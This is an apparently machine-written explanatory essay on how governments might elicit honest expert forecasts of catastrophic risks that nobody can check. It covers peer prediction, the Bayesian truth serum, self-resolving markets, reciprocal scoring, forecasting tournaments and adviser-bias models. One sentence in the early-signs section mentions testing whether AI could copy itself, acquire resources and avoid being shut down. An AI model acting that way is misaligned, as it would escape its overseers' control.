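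Honesty is an equilibrium in this example, but so is saying "reassuring" whatever the evidence. If her colleague always says it, an analyst does best to say it too. Each then loses only 0.258², or 0.067, compared with an average of 0.211 when both are honest. At a scale of 100,000 euros, they would each gain about 14,500 euros if both ignored their evidence. If both always say "alarming", each loses 0.177, so two analysts who wanted the technology banned could exaggerate and be paid more than if they were honest.

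Miller and colleagues suggest that the experts fund each other's payments, so that the total is fixed and they can't all earn more by colluding. That wouldn't stop analysts who colluded because they all wanted a ban. The organiser could also choose at random which reports to compare after they are all in, or ask an outside expert to investigate suspicious patterns. For an unprecedented catastrophe, though, the outside expert would have no outcome to check either, and would probably come from the same small field.

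Even an honest analyst with no stake may have a reason to exaggerate when others do. If campaigners who always say "alarming" make up more than 22% of the people the organiser might compare her with, and the organiser doesn't allow for this, she earns more by saying "alarming" even when her evidence is reassuring.

### Why not simply pay for agreement?

Paying analysts whenever their reports match is simpler, but it can reward them for withholding evidence. If the initial chance of high risk is 30%, the scheme works, because an analyst with alarming evidence expects a 58% chance that her colleague is alarmed too. If the initial chance is 10%, she expects only a 38% chance, so she reports "reassuring" instead. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) note in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that paying for agreement elicits only common knowledge. Peer prediction avoids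 this because the organiser treats "alarming" as a forecast of a 38% chance that her colleague will report the same, not as a bet that the reports will match.

Agreement payments have another weakness when evidence varies in strength. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, consider graders who must call an essay "high" or "low", with the dividing line slightly above the average essay. A grader who places an essay just above the line thinks there is a 48% chance that a colleague would too, so she says "low". This effectively raises the line, which gives graders just above the new line the same reason to say "low", and the process continues until everybody calls every essay "low".

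Frongillo and colleagues find that some more elaborate schemes resist this slide, but often allow only one stable dividing line, which the organiser can't choose. If a government asked experts to call a risk "alarming" when it exceeded 1%, they might use some other threshold instead.

### The Bayesian truth serum

To run peer prediction, the organiser has to know the initial probability of high risk and how reliable the evidence is. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a method that doesn't require this, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each expert gives her own answer and also predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. Her answer scores

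ln(actual share giving that answer ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. She also earns a separate score for the accuracy of her predictions.

The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. This favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In the technology example, experts with alarming evidence predict that 58% of a large panel will say "alarming", while those with reassuring evidence predict 26%. An expert with alarming evidence expects some of the panel to make the lower prediction, which would bring the average below 58%, so she expects "alarming" to be more common than predicted. She expects to score about 0.15 if she says "alarming" and −0.47 if she says "reassuring".

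*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the method on 133 people, who said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. The researchers had made up 24 of the items. Some participants could earn $25 by scoring in the top third under the truth serum, while a random third of the control group received $25. Those paid for their scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than the control group did, even when everyone also earned 10 cents for each item they said they recognised.

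The researchers had told participants that the method rewarded honesty, and this alone might have affected their answers. But in another experiment, people who received the payments without an explanation also claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. The results are encouraging for surveys, though an expert who wants to influence a government has much more at stake than 10 cents an item.

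Weaver and Prelec also doubt that real respondents satisfy the theory's assumptions. The theory assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, so people who give the same answer should make the same predictions about how others will answer. In practice, their predictions vary considerably.

### A market that ends at random

The truth serum collects answers but doesn't combine them into a probability. Srinivasan and colleagues' *self-resolving market* does both. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and each state a probability once. After each forecast, the organiser ends the market with a fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and the organiser pays earlier forecasters for moving the market towards it. If a forecaster changes the probability from q′ to q and the final forecast is r, she earns

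r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − q′)]

times the payment scale. Suppose the scale is 100,000 euros and she raises the forecast from 5% to 8%. If the market ends at 10%, she earns about 1,800 euros, and if it ends at 5%, she loses about 700.

Paying each forecaster according to the next forecast would tempt her to mislead the next forecaster. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, a forecaster believes 49%, but other evidence could have led her to 99%. The next forecaster has almost no evidence of her own and will believe whatever she hears. If the first forecaster says 99%, the next will say about 99% too. The first forecaster then scores −0.055, because the two agree closely on an extreme figure, whereas she would have scored −0.693 by being honest.

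A false forecast misleads the final forecaster less when others have forecast in between, because she also sees the evidence in their forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues' formula implies that six later forecasters are enough to make honesty the best choice if everyone's evidence is independently right 80% of the time. The organiser pays the last six forecasters a flat fee because too few people come after them. To pay an average of 20 others by their scores, the organiser would end the market with probability 1/26 after each forecast.

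Everyone could still repeat the same figure, but then nobody after the first forecaster would improve on the previous forecast, so they would all earn nothing. That makes collusion less attractive than in the two-analyst example. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under five assumptions, which experts on catastrophes may not satisfy:

| Assumption | Why it matters | Possible problem |
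|---|---|---|
| Forecasters are rational and care only about their average payment, and all know this | They can predict how others will react | Experts may dislike risk or care about the decision |
| They start with the same beliefs | They can infer each other's evidence from the forecasts | Rival schools start from different probabilities |
| Different evidence leads to different forecasts | A forecast reveals the evidence behind it | Experts may round very different estimates to "about 1%" |
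| Once the truth is known, one forecaster's evidence says nothing about another's | Later evidence can correct an earlier lie | Experts often use the same data and models |
| No evidence is almost decisive or almost worthless | Each new forecaster adds enough to dilute a lie | There may be little new evidence about something that has never happened |

The flat fee gives experts with a stake in the decision another opportunity to misreport. With these numbers, any forecaster has a 21% chance of being among the last six, in which case exaggerating costs her nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues leave real-world tests of the market to future work.

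### Paying for evidence

A government that reads only the final probability can't tell whether it rests on good evidence or on experts copying each other. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose paying people for evidence as well as forecasts. Their main example is a market on which of several AI models is best at a task, with test questions as the evidence. If nobody can observe the outcome, the market ends after it receives a set number of pieces of evidence. A lottery then picks the answer, and answers with more supporting evidence have better odds.

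The lottery discourages people from withholding evidence that would hurt their bets. Suppose the market closes after 100 pieces of evidence and one trader holds ten of them. At one setting of the lottery, hiding her evidence can shift the chance of either of two answers by at most five percentage points. But at that setting, the lottery picks an answer only 73% of the time even if all 100 pieces support it. Traders are therefore forecasting the lottery's result rather than the underlying event. Hossain and colleagues accept this because the organiser can also analyse the evidence directly.

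This would be harder for a catastrophe than for a comparison of AI models. If one model answers 60 of 100 relevant questions correctly and another answers 40, the totals are a reasonable measure of which is better. But a 2% risk of a pandemic doesn't mean 2% of the evidence points to one. The market also pays traders less for evidence when the forecast is close to 0% or 100%. A trader who submits evidence without changing the forecast earns about a seventh as much at 2% as at 50%, although a government might badly need to know whether a risk is 2% or 10%.

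Hossain and colleagues' proofs cover people who withhold evidence but not those who invent it. They considered using peer prediction to check submissions, but its guarantees typically require reviewers with no outside interests, and a reviewer might have money in the market. They instead propose having a language model judge submissions. Anyone who thinks the model has made a mistake can stake money on a challenge, and loses the money if the model rejects the challenge.

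### Rival schools and shared mistakes

The two-analyst scheme can tolerate some disagreement about the initial probability of high risk. If the organiser uses 30%, an analyst who would have started anywhere from about 13% to 70% still does best to report her evidence honestly, provided she expects her colleague to do the same. A sceptical analyst who would have started at 2% expects only a 25% chance that her colleague's evidence is alarming, even when her own is, so she earns more by saying "reassuring". An analyst who would have started at 80% earns more by saying "alarming" even when her evidence is reassuring. From these two analysts, the organiser learns only whether they started out sceptical or alarmed, and nothing about their evidence.

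Miller and colleagues suggest asking experts for their beliefs before they see the evidence. That could work for referees who are about to read a grant proposal. But someone who has studied pandemics for twenty years may no longer be able to say what she would have believed without the evidence.

A large panel of experts could help. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, proves that honesty can be approximately an equilibrium even when participants start with different beliefs. The proof assumes many participants whose initial beliefs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Experts who trained under the same few professors may not have independent beliefs, and a government may have only a dozen experts to ask.

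Shared mistakes are a problem even if everyone starts with the same beliefs. Suppose all the experts on a danger rely on one computer model, and an analyst discovers a bug that makes it exaggerate the risk. She believes the risk is low but expects 90% of her colleagues to remain alarmed. In the two-analyst scheme, she earns more by saying "alarming", so the organiser is paying her to hide the bug. Miller and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in employees who know both their own opinion and their boss's. No scoring rule based on the boss's report can isolate such an employee's own opinion.

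One suggested way to overcome outside interests is to increase the payment scale, but the organiser must know how large those interests might be. For a stake of 4 million euros, like the flood adviser's, the scale would have to be about 39 million if the initial chance of high risk was 30%, and 8.4 billion if it was 1%. If an analyst believes that falsely reporting "alarming" could save millions of lives, no realistic payment would be enough.

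## What has happened when such rewards were tried on catastrophic risks?

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a form of peer prediction simple enough to use on questions about pandemics and human extinction. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. If she thinks the others are competent and looking for the right answer, her best guess at their median should be her own best estimate.

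With a quadratic penalty, this deters exaggeration as strongly as scoring against the outcome would, but exposes the adviser to much less risk. Suppose the hydrologist with a stake of 9,000 euros believes 7% and expects the other group's median to be 7%. Saying 10% adds 0.0009 to her expected loss, so a multiplier of 10 million still offsets her stake. If she honestly says 7% and the other median is 12%, she owes 25,000 euros, whereas scoring against the outcome would leave her owing 8.6 million after a flood.

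However, an expert minimizes the penalty by reporting what she expects others to say, even if she believes something else. If she thinks the risk is 30% but expects the other group to say 5%, she does best to report 5%.

### Settling on a lazy answer

Karger and colleagues imagine asking three forecasters how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three agree. Everyone saying 0 is an equilibrium, as is everyone giving either of the other answers, because anyone who switched alone would lose the prize.

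Now suppose Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group will. They can win only by matching her, so they do the modelling too. This assumes that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer.

Karger and colleagues also reply to four worries. A forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic may copy its optimism, but they argue that she has little reason to expect bias from people with excellent records. She may also leave out evidence she thinks the others don't have, such as an untranslated article. Large teams that share their findings reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Organisers can discourage laziness by requiring visible contributions and rewarding good explanations. They can stop friends on opposite teams from coordinating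 their answers by hiding who belongs to which team or adding more teams.

The reply about bias is least convincing for catastrophes, since a good record on elections is weak evidence of how well someone will judge the chance of extinction. The formal argument for honesty also assumes that nobody starts with any idea of the answer. In the earlier rainfall example, everyone knew the average, and a forecaster whose evidence pointed to 8 centimetres above it believed the answer was 4 above. Suppose she and her colleagues care equally about being right and about matching each other. If her colleagues give their own evidence a weight of *w*, she expects their median to be 4*w* above the average, and she aims halfway between that and 4. In equilibrium she uses the same weight as they do, so 8*w* = 2 + 2*w*, which makes *w* one third and her forecast about 2.7. If they care only about matching, they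 all do best by giving the same figure, most naturally the average, and the organiser learns nothing from their evidence.

### Two trials

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions that would soon have answers. They asked 1,284 people to predict ten figures for 30 June, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and Covid deaths in India. They randomly assigned each person to compete for accuracy prizes, to compete at matching a panel of 17 superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-run questions), or to enter a prize draw in which accuracy didn't matter. The superforecasters answered the same questions.

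| Group | People | Median error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Prize draw | 433 | −0.34 |
| Matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Accuracy prizes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

People who competed at matching were about as accurate as those who competed for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than the group with no incentive. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person considered possible, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

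This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But the superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes, so the matching group was predicting a panel that expected to be scored against actual outcomes. No such panel exists for human extinction. No decision depended on the forecasts either, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can deter misreporting by an expert with a stake in the decision.

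In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies. Karger and colleagues asked them to assume that the government acted immediately. Otherwise a mask mandate could have looked deadly, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected that combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives in 2020, at over 40,000.

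Nobody can check those estimates directly, but the forecasters also predicted how many deaths there would be if policy did not change suddenly. Their median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. There were actually nearly 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The teams' agreement on policies is therefore weak evidence that they were right.

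Karger and colleagues found that later research broadly supported parts of the ranking, though several studies found weaker effects from stay-at-home orders. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021), a blog post about the method, explains that even a perfect match with the best published study wouldn't be impressive, because forecasters trying to guess each other's answers might all find that study and repeat its results.

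In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the difference at 15% on average, roughly the gap between 7% and 8%. This is small, but these forecasters had no reason to favor any particular policy.

### The extinction tournament

Users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, have joked about giving extinction a low probability because they won't get a score if everyone is dead. One very active user thought some of them were serious.

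The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, tried another approach in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, debated them in teams and competed to write persuasive explanations. Karger described the rewards in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute set money aside to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. For long-run risks, participants could earn money by predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say, but they were not paid for the accuracy of their own stated beliefs, which are the tournament's headline figures.

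| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

An AI expert who expected the superforecasters to say 0.4% could predict that for the prize and still give 3% as her own belief. She would be paid the same whether her 3% was sincere or exaggerated. If the institute had scored her own estimate against the superforecasters' median, she would have done best to say 0.4%, and the gap between the groups would have closed without anyone changing her mind. Scoring her against other AI experts would have preserved the gap. So neither agreement nor disagreement between the groups would prove whether participants were honest.

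Participants' guesses about each other's forecasts offer a little more evidence. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Someone who exaggerated her own figure to influence policy would still have had a reason to predict other people's figures accurately, because accurate predictions earned money. The overestimates therefore suggest sincere worry, although a participant might also have inflated both figures to seem consistent.

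Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reported that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. Those lower estimates are not necessarily better, because if people assume that others think much as they do, those whose own views are close to the median will predict it best, even if the median is wrong.

The gap has several possible explanations besides strategic misreporting. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often (51% compared with 19%), so those who stayed may have been unusual. Some participants may have adjusted their estimates to avoid looking extreme. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others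 treated 10%, a published estimate in the briefing materials, as the highest figure they could respectably give.

People also struggle to put numbers on rare events. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, close to the one in 50,000 he thought correct. She had no reason to mislead anyone, but her estimate rose at least fourteenfold, which is more than the eightfold gap between the two groups on AI extinction.

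### Trusting the people with the best record

A government might try to settle the disagreement by trusting whichever group has been more accurate on questions it can check. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so:

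| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results favour the experts on AI, but the four are closely related, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. The experts also expected rapid progress where it didn't happen. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts' better record on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect new technology sooner.

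Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. On this evidence, a government that gave more weight to the most accurate participants would have no reason to change its estimate of the chance of extinction. Short-run records may still help exclude very poor forecasters, since members of the public did much worse than either group. But individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That rule would have a good record before an unprecedented catastrophe but would fail to predict it.

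The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, and the AI experts put it at 0.02%. Waiting until 2030 won't help much in judging between these estimates, because humanity's survival would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.0002.

Relying on track records could also help a strategic expert, who could earn trust by answering short-run questions honestly and then exaggerate on questions nobody can check. This would fit the forecasts of the people most worried about AI, which were extreme for the long run but not for the short run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a different explanation. They say people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them.

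### Watching for early signs

An organiser who can't score an expert on the catastrophe itself could score her on events that would make it more or less likely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest choosing early signs that are closely related to the long-run danger but not to each other. They would also pair each distant question with a reciprocal one, which asks forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers, so that they get a score within days.

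Suppose an expert gives AI a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. She thinks there is a 20% chance of a reassuring sign by 2030, after which her estimate would be 6.2%. Without the sign it would be 29.7%. Her figures are consistent, because

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A proper scoring rule can reward her for honestly reporting 20%, but the 6.2% and the 29.7% may never be testable. If she wanted to report a 35% risk, she could keep the 20% and raise the 29.7% to 42.2%.

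For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 concerned about it. Over eight weeks in 2023, they looked for developments by 2030 that would change their minds. They also estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included permanent collapse as well as extinction. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement.

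One of the best signs they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In a related project, interviews with AI experts and superforecasters produced questions that were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms. Better questions may therefore help, but they would have to be much better than these to settle this dispute.

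Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

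The two sides might also agree on what a government should do. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If the government's threshold for acting is below 1%, neither side needs to distort its estimate to get the precaution taken.

### Asking the same experts again

Rewards can also depend on later opinion instead of the final outcome. The Astral Codex Ten post describes a chain of prediction markets. Traders today bet on the price of a market five years from now, traders in that market bet on the price of the next one, and so on until the last market, where traders bet on the event itself. If experts expect later traders to be better informed, they have a reason to forecast the truth, but anyone who can influence later opinion can also influence the payment.

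The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, introduced in November 2025, asks some questions of this kind. For the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, defined as an affordable system better than most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance, with 2050 as the most likely midpoint if it happened. This is a forecast of the panel's opinion, which is easy to misread. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) show that the institute had to correct its own description of a question that asked panelists to predict the panel's answer.

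Because the panel answers regularly, researchers can see how its members revise their forecasts. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040 more than experts did, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. Researchers can also check some forecasts within months. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The actual figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and METR reported 3.1 hours for a new model in May, before the survey closed.

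In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would come by 2035, so researchers may be able to score some of these forecasts fairly soon.

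The survey also covered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. In 2030, researchers can check how fast AI progressed, but not whether these risk estimates were accurate. Suppose progress could only be slow or rapid, and an expert accepted both figures and gave rapid progress a 30% chance. Her overall estimate would be 4.4%. To raise it to 6%, she could claim that rapid progress had a 50% chance, but researchers could then penalise her under a scoring rule in 2030. Or she could raise the 10% to about 15% and probably never face a penalty.

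## Do more advisers, disclosed interests or demands for evidence make advice more honest?

When there is no outcome to score, a government might rely on its advisers to correct each other. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to two advisers who both know the exact truth and speak one after the other. In their model, if both advisers want more protection than the government does, the government gains nothing by also consulting the second, since neither has much reason to correct an exaggeration that suits her too. If one wants more protection than the government and the other wants less, consulting both always helps, and the government may learn the exact truth if the first adviser can reply to the second.

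### How rebuttal works

Suppose the right level of flood protection is 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A worried adviser wants 0.35 and a reluctant one wants 0.25. The government accepts the worried adviser's figure unless the reluctant one replaces it with a lower one. To prevent abuse, the government allows only replacements that wouldn't benefit the reluctant adviser if the worried adviser's figure were true.

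The true probability is 0.30, and the reluctant adviser wants the figure to be 0.25. If the worried adviser says 0.35, the reluctant adviser may reply with 0.25 or less, because if 0.35 were true she would want 0.30, and 0.25 is just as far from that as 0.35 is. She can therefore reply with exactly the figure she wants, and the exaggeration backfires. If the worried adviser honestly says 0.30, the highest permitted reply is 0.20. That is as far from 0.25 as 0.30 is, so the reluctant adviser lets the figure stand.

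This fails near zero, where the probabilities of most catastrophes lie. If the truth is 0.04 and the worried adviser says 0.09, any permitted reply from the reluctant adviser would have to be below zero. The government can fix this by reversing the roles whenever the first figure is below 0.10. It then accepts the reluctant adviser's figure unless the worried adviser replaces it with a higher figure on the same terms. If the reluctant adviser says 0, the worried adviser can answer 0.10, so the reluctant adviser does better by saying 0.04.

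The scheme treats every disagreement as a sign that somebody is lying, which makes sense only if both advisers know the truth. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, examined what happens if each adviser has a small chance of being honestly wrong. Suppose two advisers who know the truth both want more protection, and report separately to a government that believes the lower figure. If one is honest, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, so honesty is an equilibrium, although they could agree in advance to exaggerate together. But if advisers can make mistakes and one says 0.30 while the other says 0.40, either could be wrong, and the government's best guess is about 0.35. An adviser who knows the answer is 0.30 and wants 0.35 can therefore get it by saying 0.40 when the other says 0.30.

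Battaglini proved that when two advisers report on a single quantity and make honest mistakes, even rarely, there is no equilibrium in which both tell the whole truth. Experts on catastrophes often disagree honestly, so a government that punished disagreement would often punish experts who had reported honestly.

### Asking each adviser about something else

Opposed advisers are more useful when a decision has several parts. Battaglini (2002) proved that the decision-maker can then generally learn everything the advisers know, however large their biases.

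Suppose Congress is setting limits on car emissions, which affect both health and jobs. Carmakers agree with Congress about health but want to protect more jobs, while environmentalists agree with Congress about jobs but want more protection for health. Congress can ask the carmakers about health and the environmentalists about jobs. Neither group gains by lying, because its answer affects only the part of the decision on which it agrees with Congress. The arrangement still works if advisers make rare mistakes, because advisers who answer different questions can't contradict each other.

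When Congress debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, supporters of tighter rules presented a great deal of information about health and almost ignored the economy, while opponents talked mainly about unemployment, according to an account that Battaglini quotes. In Battaglini's model, Congress should trust these claims least unless it can check them.

The arrangement is less attractive when the advisers are themselves unsure. Congress has to ignore what carmakers say about jobs in their industry, even though carmakers may know the most about this. If large health benefits tend to come with large job losses, Congress would also want to use the carmakers' answer about health to improve an uncertain estimate of the job losses, which would give the carmakers a reason to distort that answer. The arrangement also requires a second question, so it can't be used when the government wants only the probability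 of one catastrophe.

### Revealing the adviser's bias

In the single-adviser model, an adviser with a known bias of 0.25 can convey nothing. But if the government knows only the size of her bias, and thinks she is equally likely to want more protection or less, then in one equilibrium she can usefully say "high" or "low". An adviser who wants more protection says "high" whenever her credence is above 0.25, and one who wants less says it only above 0.75. The government builds 0.69 when it hears "high" and 0.31 when it hears "low", and its expected squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.048.

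A government that knew the adviser wanted more protection would ignore the word "high". A government that didn't know her preference would have to consider that she might be a reluctant adviser who would say it only in serious danger. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found that in many cases both the adviser and the decision-maker are better off if the bias stays hidden. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, note that correcting for a known bias gives the expert a reason to exaggerate more, as in the single-adviser model.

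Disclosing an adviser's interests can help when she advises on more than one danger. Suppose she always wants the government to be as worried as possible about both floods and epidemics. The government can't trust her when she calls either danger serious, but it can trust her about which is worse, because ranking one as worse raises its concern about that danger and lowers its concern about the other. If she cares more about floods, the government has to respond less to what she says about them, so it needs to know her priorities.

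Real listeners may not make these adjustments. In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest could lower people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure they felt to follow it. Some felt obliged to help the adviser get what she wanted. More encouragingly, Sah and Loewenstein (2013), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that disclosure leads advisers to avoid conflicts when they can. Doctors, for example, can refuse gifts from drug companies. But an expert who would misreport because she values lives more highly than the treasury does can't avoid her conflict so easily.

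### Publishing what each adviser said

Publishing advice can discourage candour even among unbiased advisers. An example in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) can be applied to an inspector who decides whether to close power plants, half of which have a dangerous fault. An able inspector's tests always detect a fault if there is one, but also indicate a fault half the time when there is none. A poor inspector's tests indicate a fault half the time, whether or not there is one. Nobody, including the inspector, knows which kind she is, and the two are equally likely.

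Suppose the public expects her to follow her tests, sees her decision and later learns whether the plant had a fault. It then rates her chance of being able as follows:

| | Plant had a fault | Plant had no fault |
|---|---|---|
| She closed it | 67% | 50% |
| She left it open | 0% | 50% |

Closing a plant never hurts the expert's reputation and sometimes helps it, so she would close every plant regardless of what her tests found, and she would be right half the time. If the public learned only whether she had been right, following her tests would serve her best, and she would be right 62.5% of the time.

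Publishing an expert's advice leads her to ignore her tests and report the finding that makes her look able only if that finding is much better evidence of ability than the other. Otherwise she still follows her tests, and the public can judge her ability more accurately. Prat also finds that only the fear of being proved wrong deters experts from conforming in this way, so publishing advice is riskier when people are less likely to observe its consequences. Sweden's freedom of information law is consistent with this finding, because it lets officials withhold internal recommendations until the government has carried out the decision.

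### Publishing how many lean each way

A government may want to keep its experts' names on their reports, so that they have reputations to protect, without disclosing every expert's interests. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) studies a panel answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a chemical is dangerous. Each expert has an interest, such as industry funding, that makes one answer easier to give. The experts submit sealed, named reports that they can't change. An auditor then publishes each expert's interest, only the number of experts who lean each way, or nothing about their interests. Once the truth is known, the public reassesses each expert's ability.

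The government learns as much about the chemical from the count as it would from the full list, if the experts report in the same way under both. Suppose the two members of a panel lean in opposite directions, and they disagree. Either both gave the answer that suited their interests, or both went against them. Either way, their reports cancel out, so the government doesn't need to know who leans which way. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that this holds for a panel of any size, provided all members are equally likely to follow evidence that conflicts with their interests. It can fail when experts with different interests differ in how informative their reports are.

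Experts' incentives, however, depend on whether their interests are named, kept secret or published only as a count. If the public knows that an expert takes industry money and she wrongly calls a chemical safe, it blames the money and barely lowers its opinion of her ability. Naming her interest therefore gives her an excuse, which secrecy removes. Publishing only the number of members with each interest can encourage honesty even more than secrecy does. If four members have an interest in saying "dangerous" and five say it, the public knows that at least one of the five went against her interest. It doesn't know which one, so it has to reconsider its opinion of all of them.

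To compare the policies, Lukyanov and Salakhov start with a panel whose members almost always say what suits their interests. They ask how quickly the reputational reward for following contrary evidence grows as members begin to do so. In a very large panel, the answers for naming, secrecy and publishing the count are in the ratio 1:4:5. Their formulas give these values on the same scale:

| Panel size | Interests named | Interests secret | Count published | Count published, truth never known |
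|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Very large | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Publishing the count is better than secrecy only on panels of ten or more. For some strengths of career concern, publishing the count can support an equilibrium in which a large panel conveys information, while under the other two policies every member follows her own interest. But the uninformative equilibrium exists under all three policies, so publishing the count doesn't guarantee honest advice.

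The ratio depends on the strong assumptions that each expert is equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others, and that when experts report, they don't know their own ability or how the panel leans. The auditor must also be able to verify the experts' interests, and the public must not already know them. A panel of well-known campaigners and company scientists would fail that last condition.

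The experts also don't care what the government decides. Speaking against their interests leaves them worse off, but they gain nothing from getting a chemical banned or a barrier built. The result therefore applies better to a scientist who would embarrass her sponsor than to the flood adviser who wants the barrier.

The last column matters most for catastrophes. When nobody ever learns the truth, naming and secrecy both give a value of zero, while the count still gives experts some reason to be candid, because the public can compare each report with the rest of the panel. This result covers only small departures from a panel in which every expert follows her interest. Lukyanov and Salakhov don't prove that an equilibrium exists in which such a panel is informative, and they assume that the experts' evidence is independent.

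### Demanding evidence

A government can rely less on its advisers' motives if it can check the evidence they present. In separate 1981 papers, Grossman and Milgrom argued that an expert who can withhold evidence but not fake it may end up revealing all of it.

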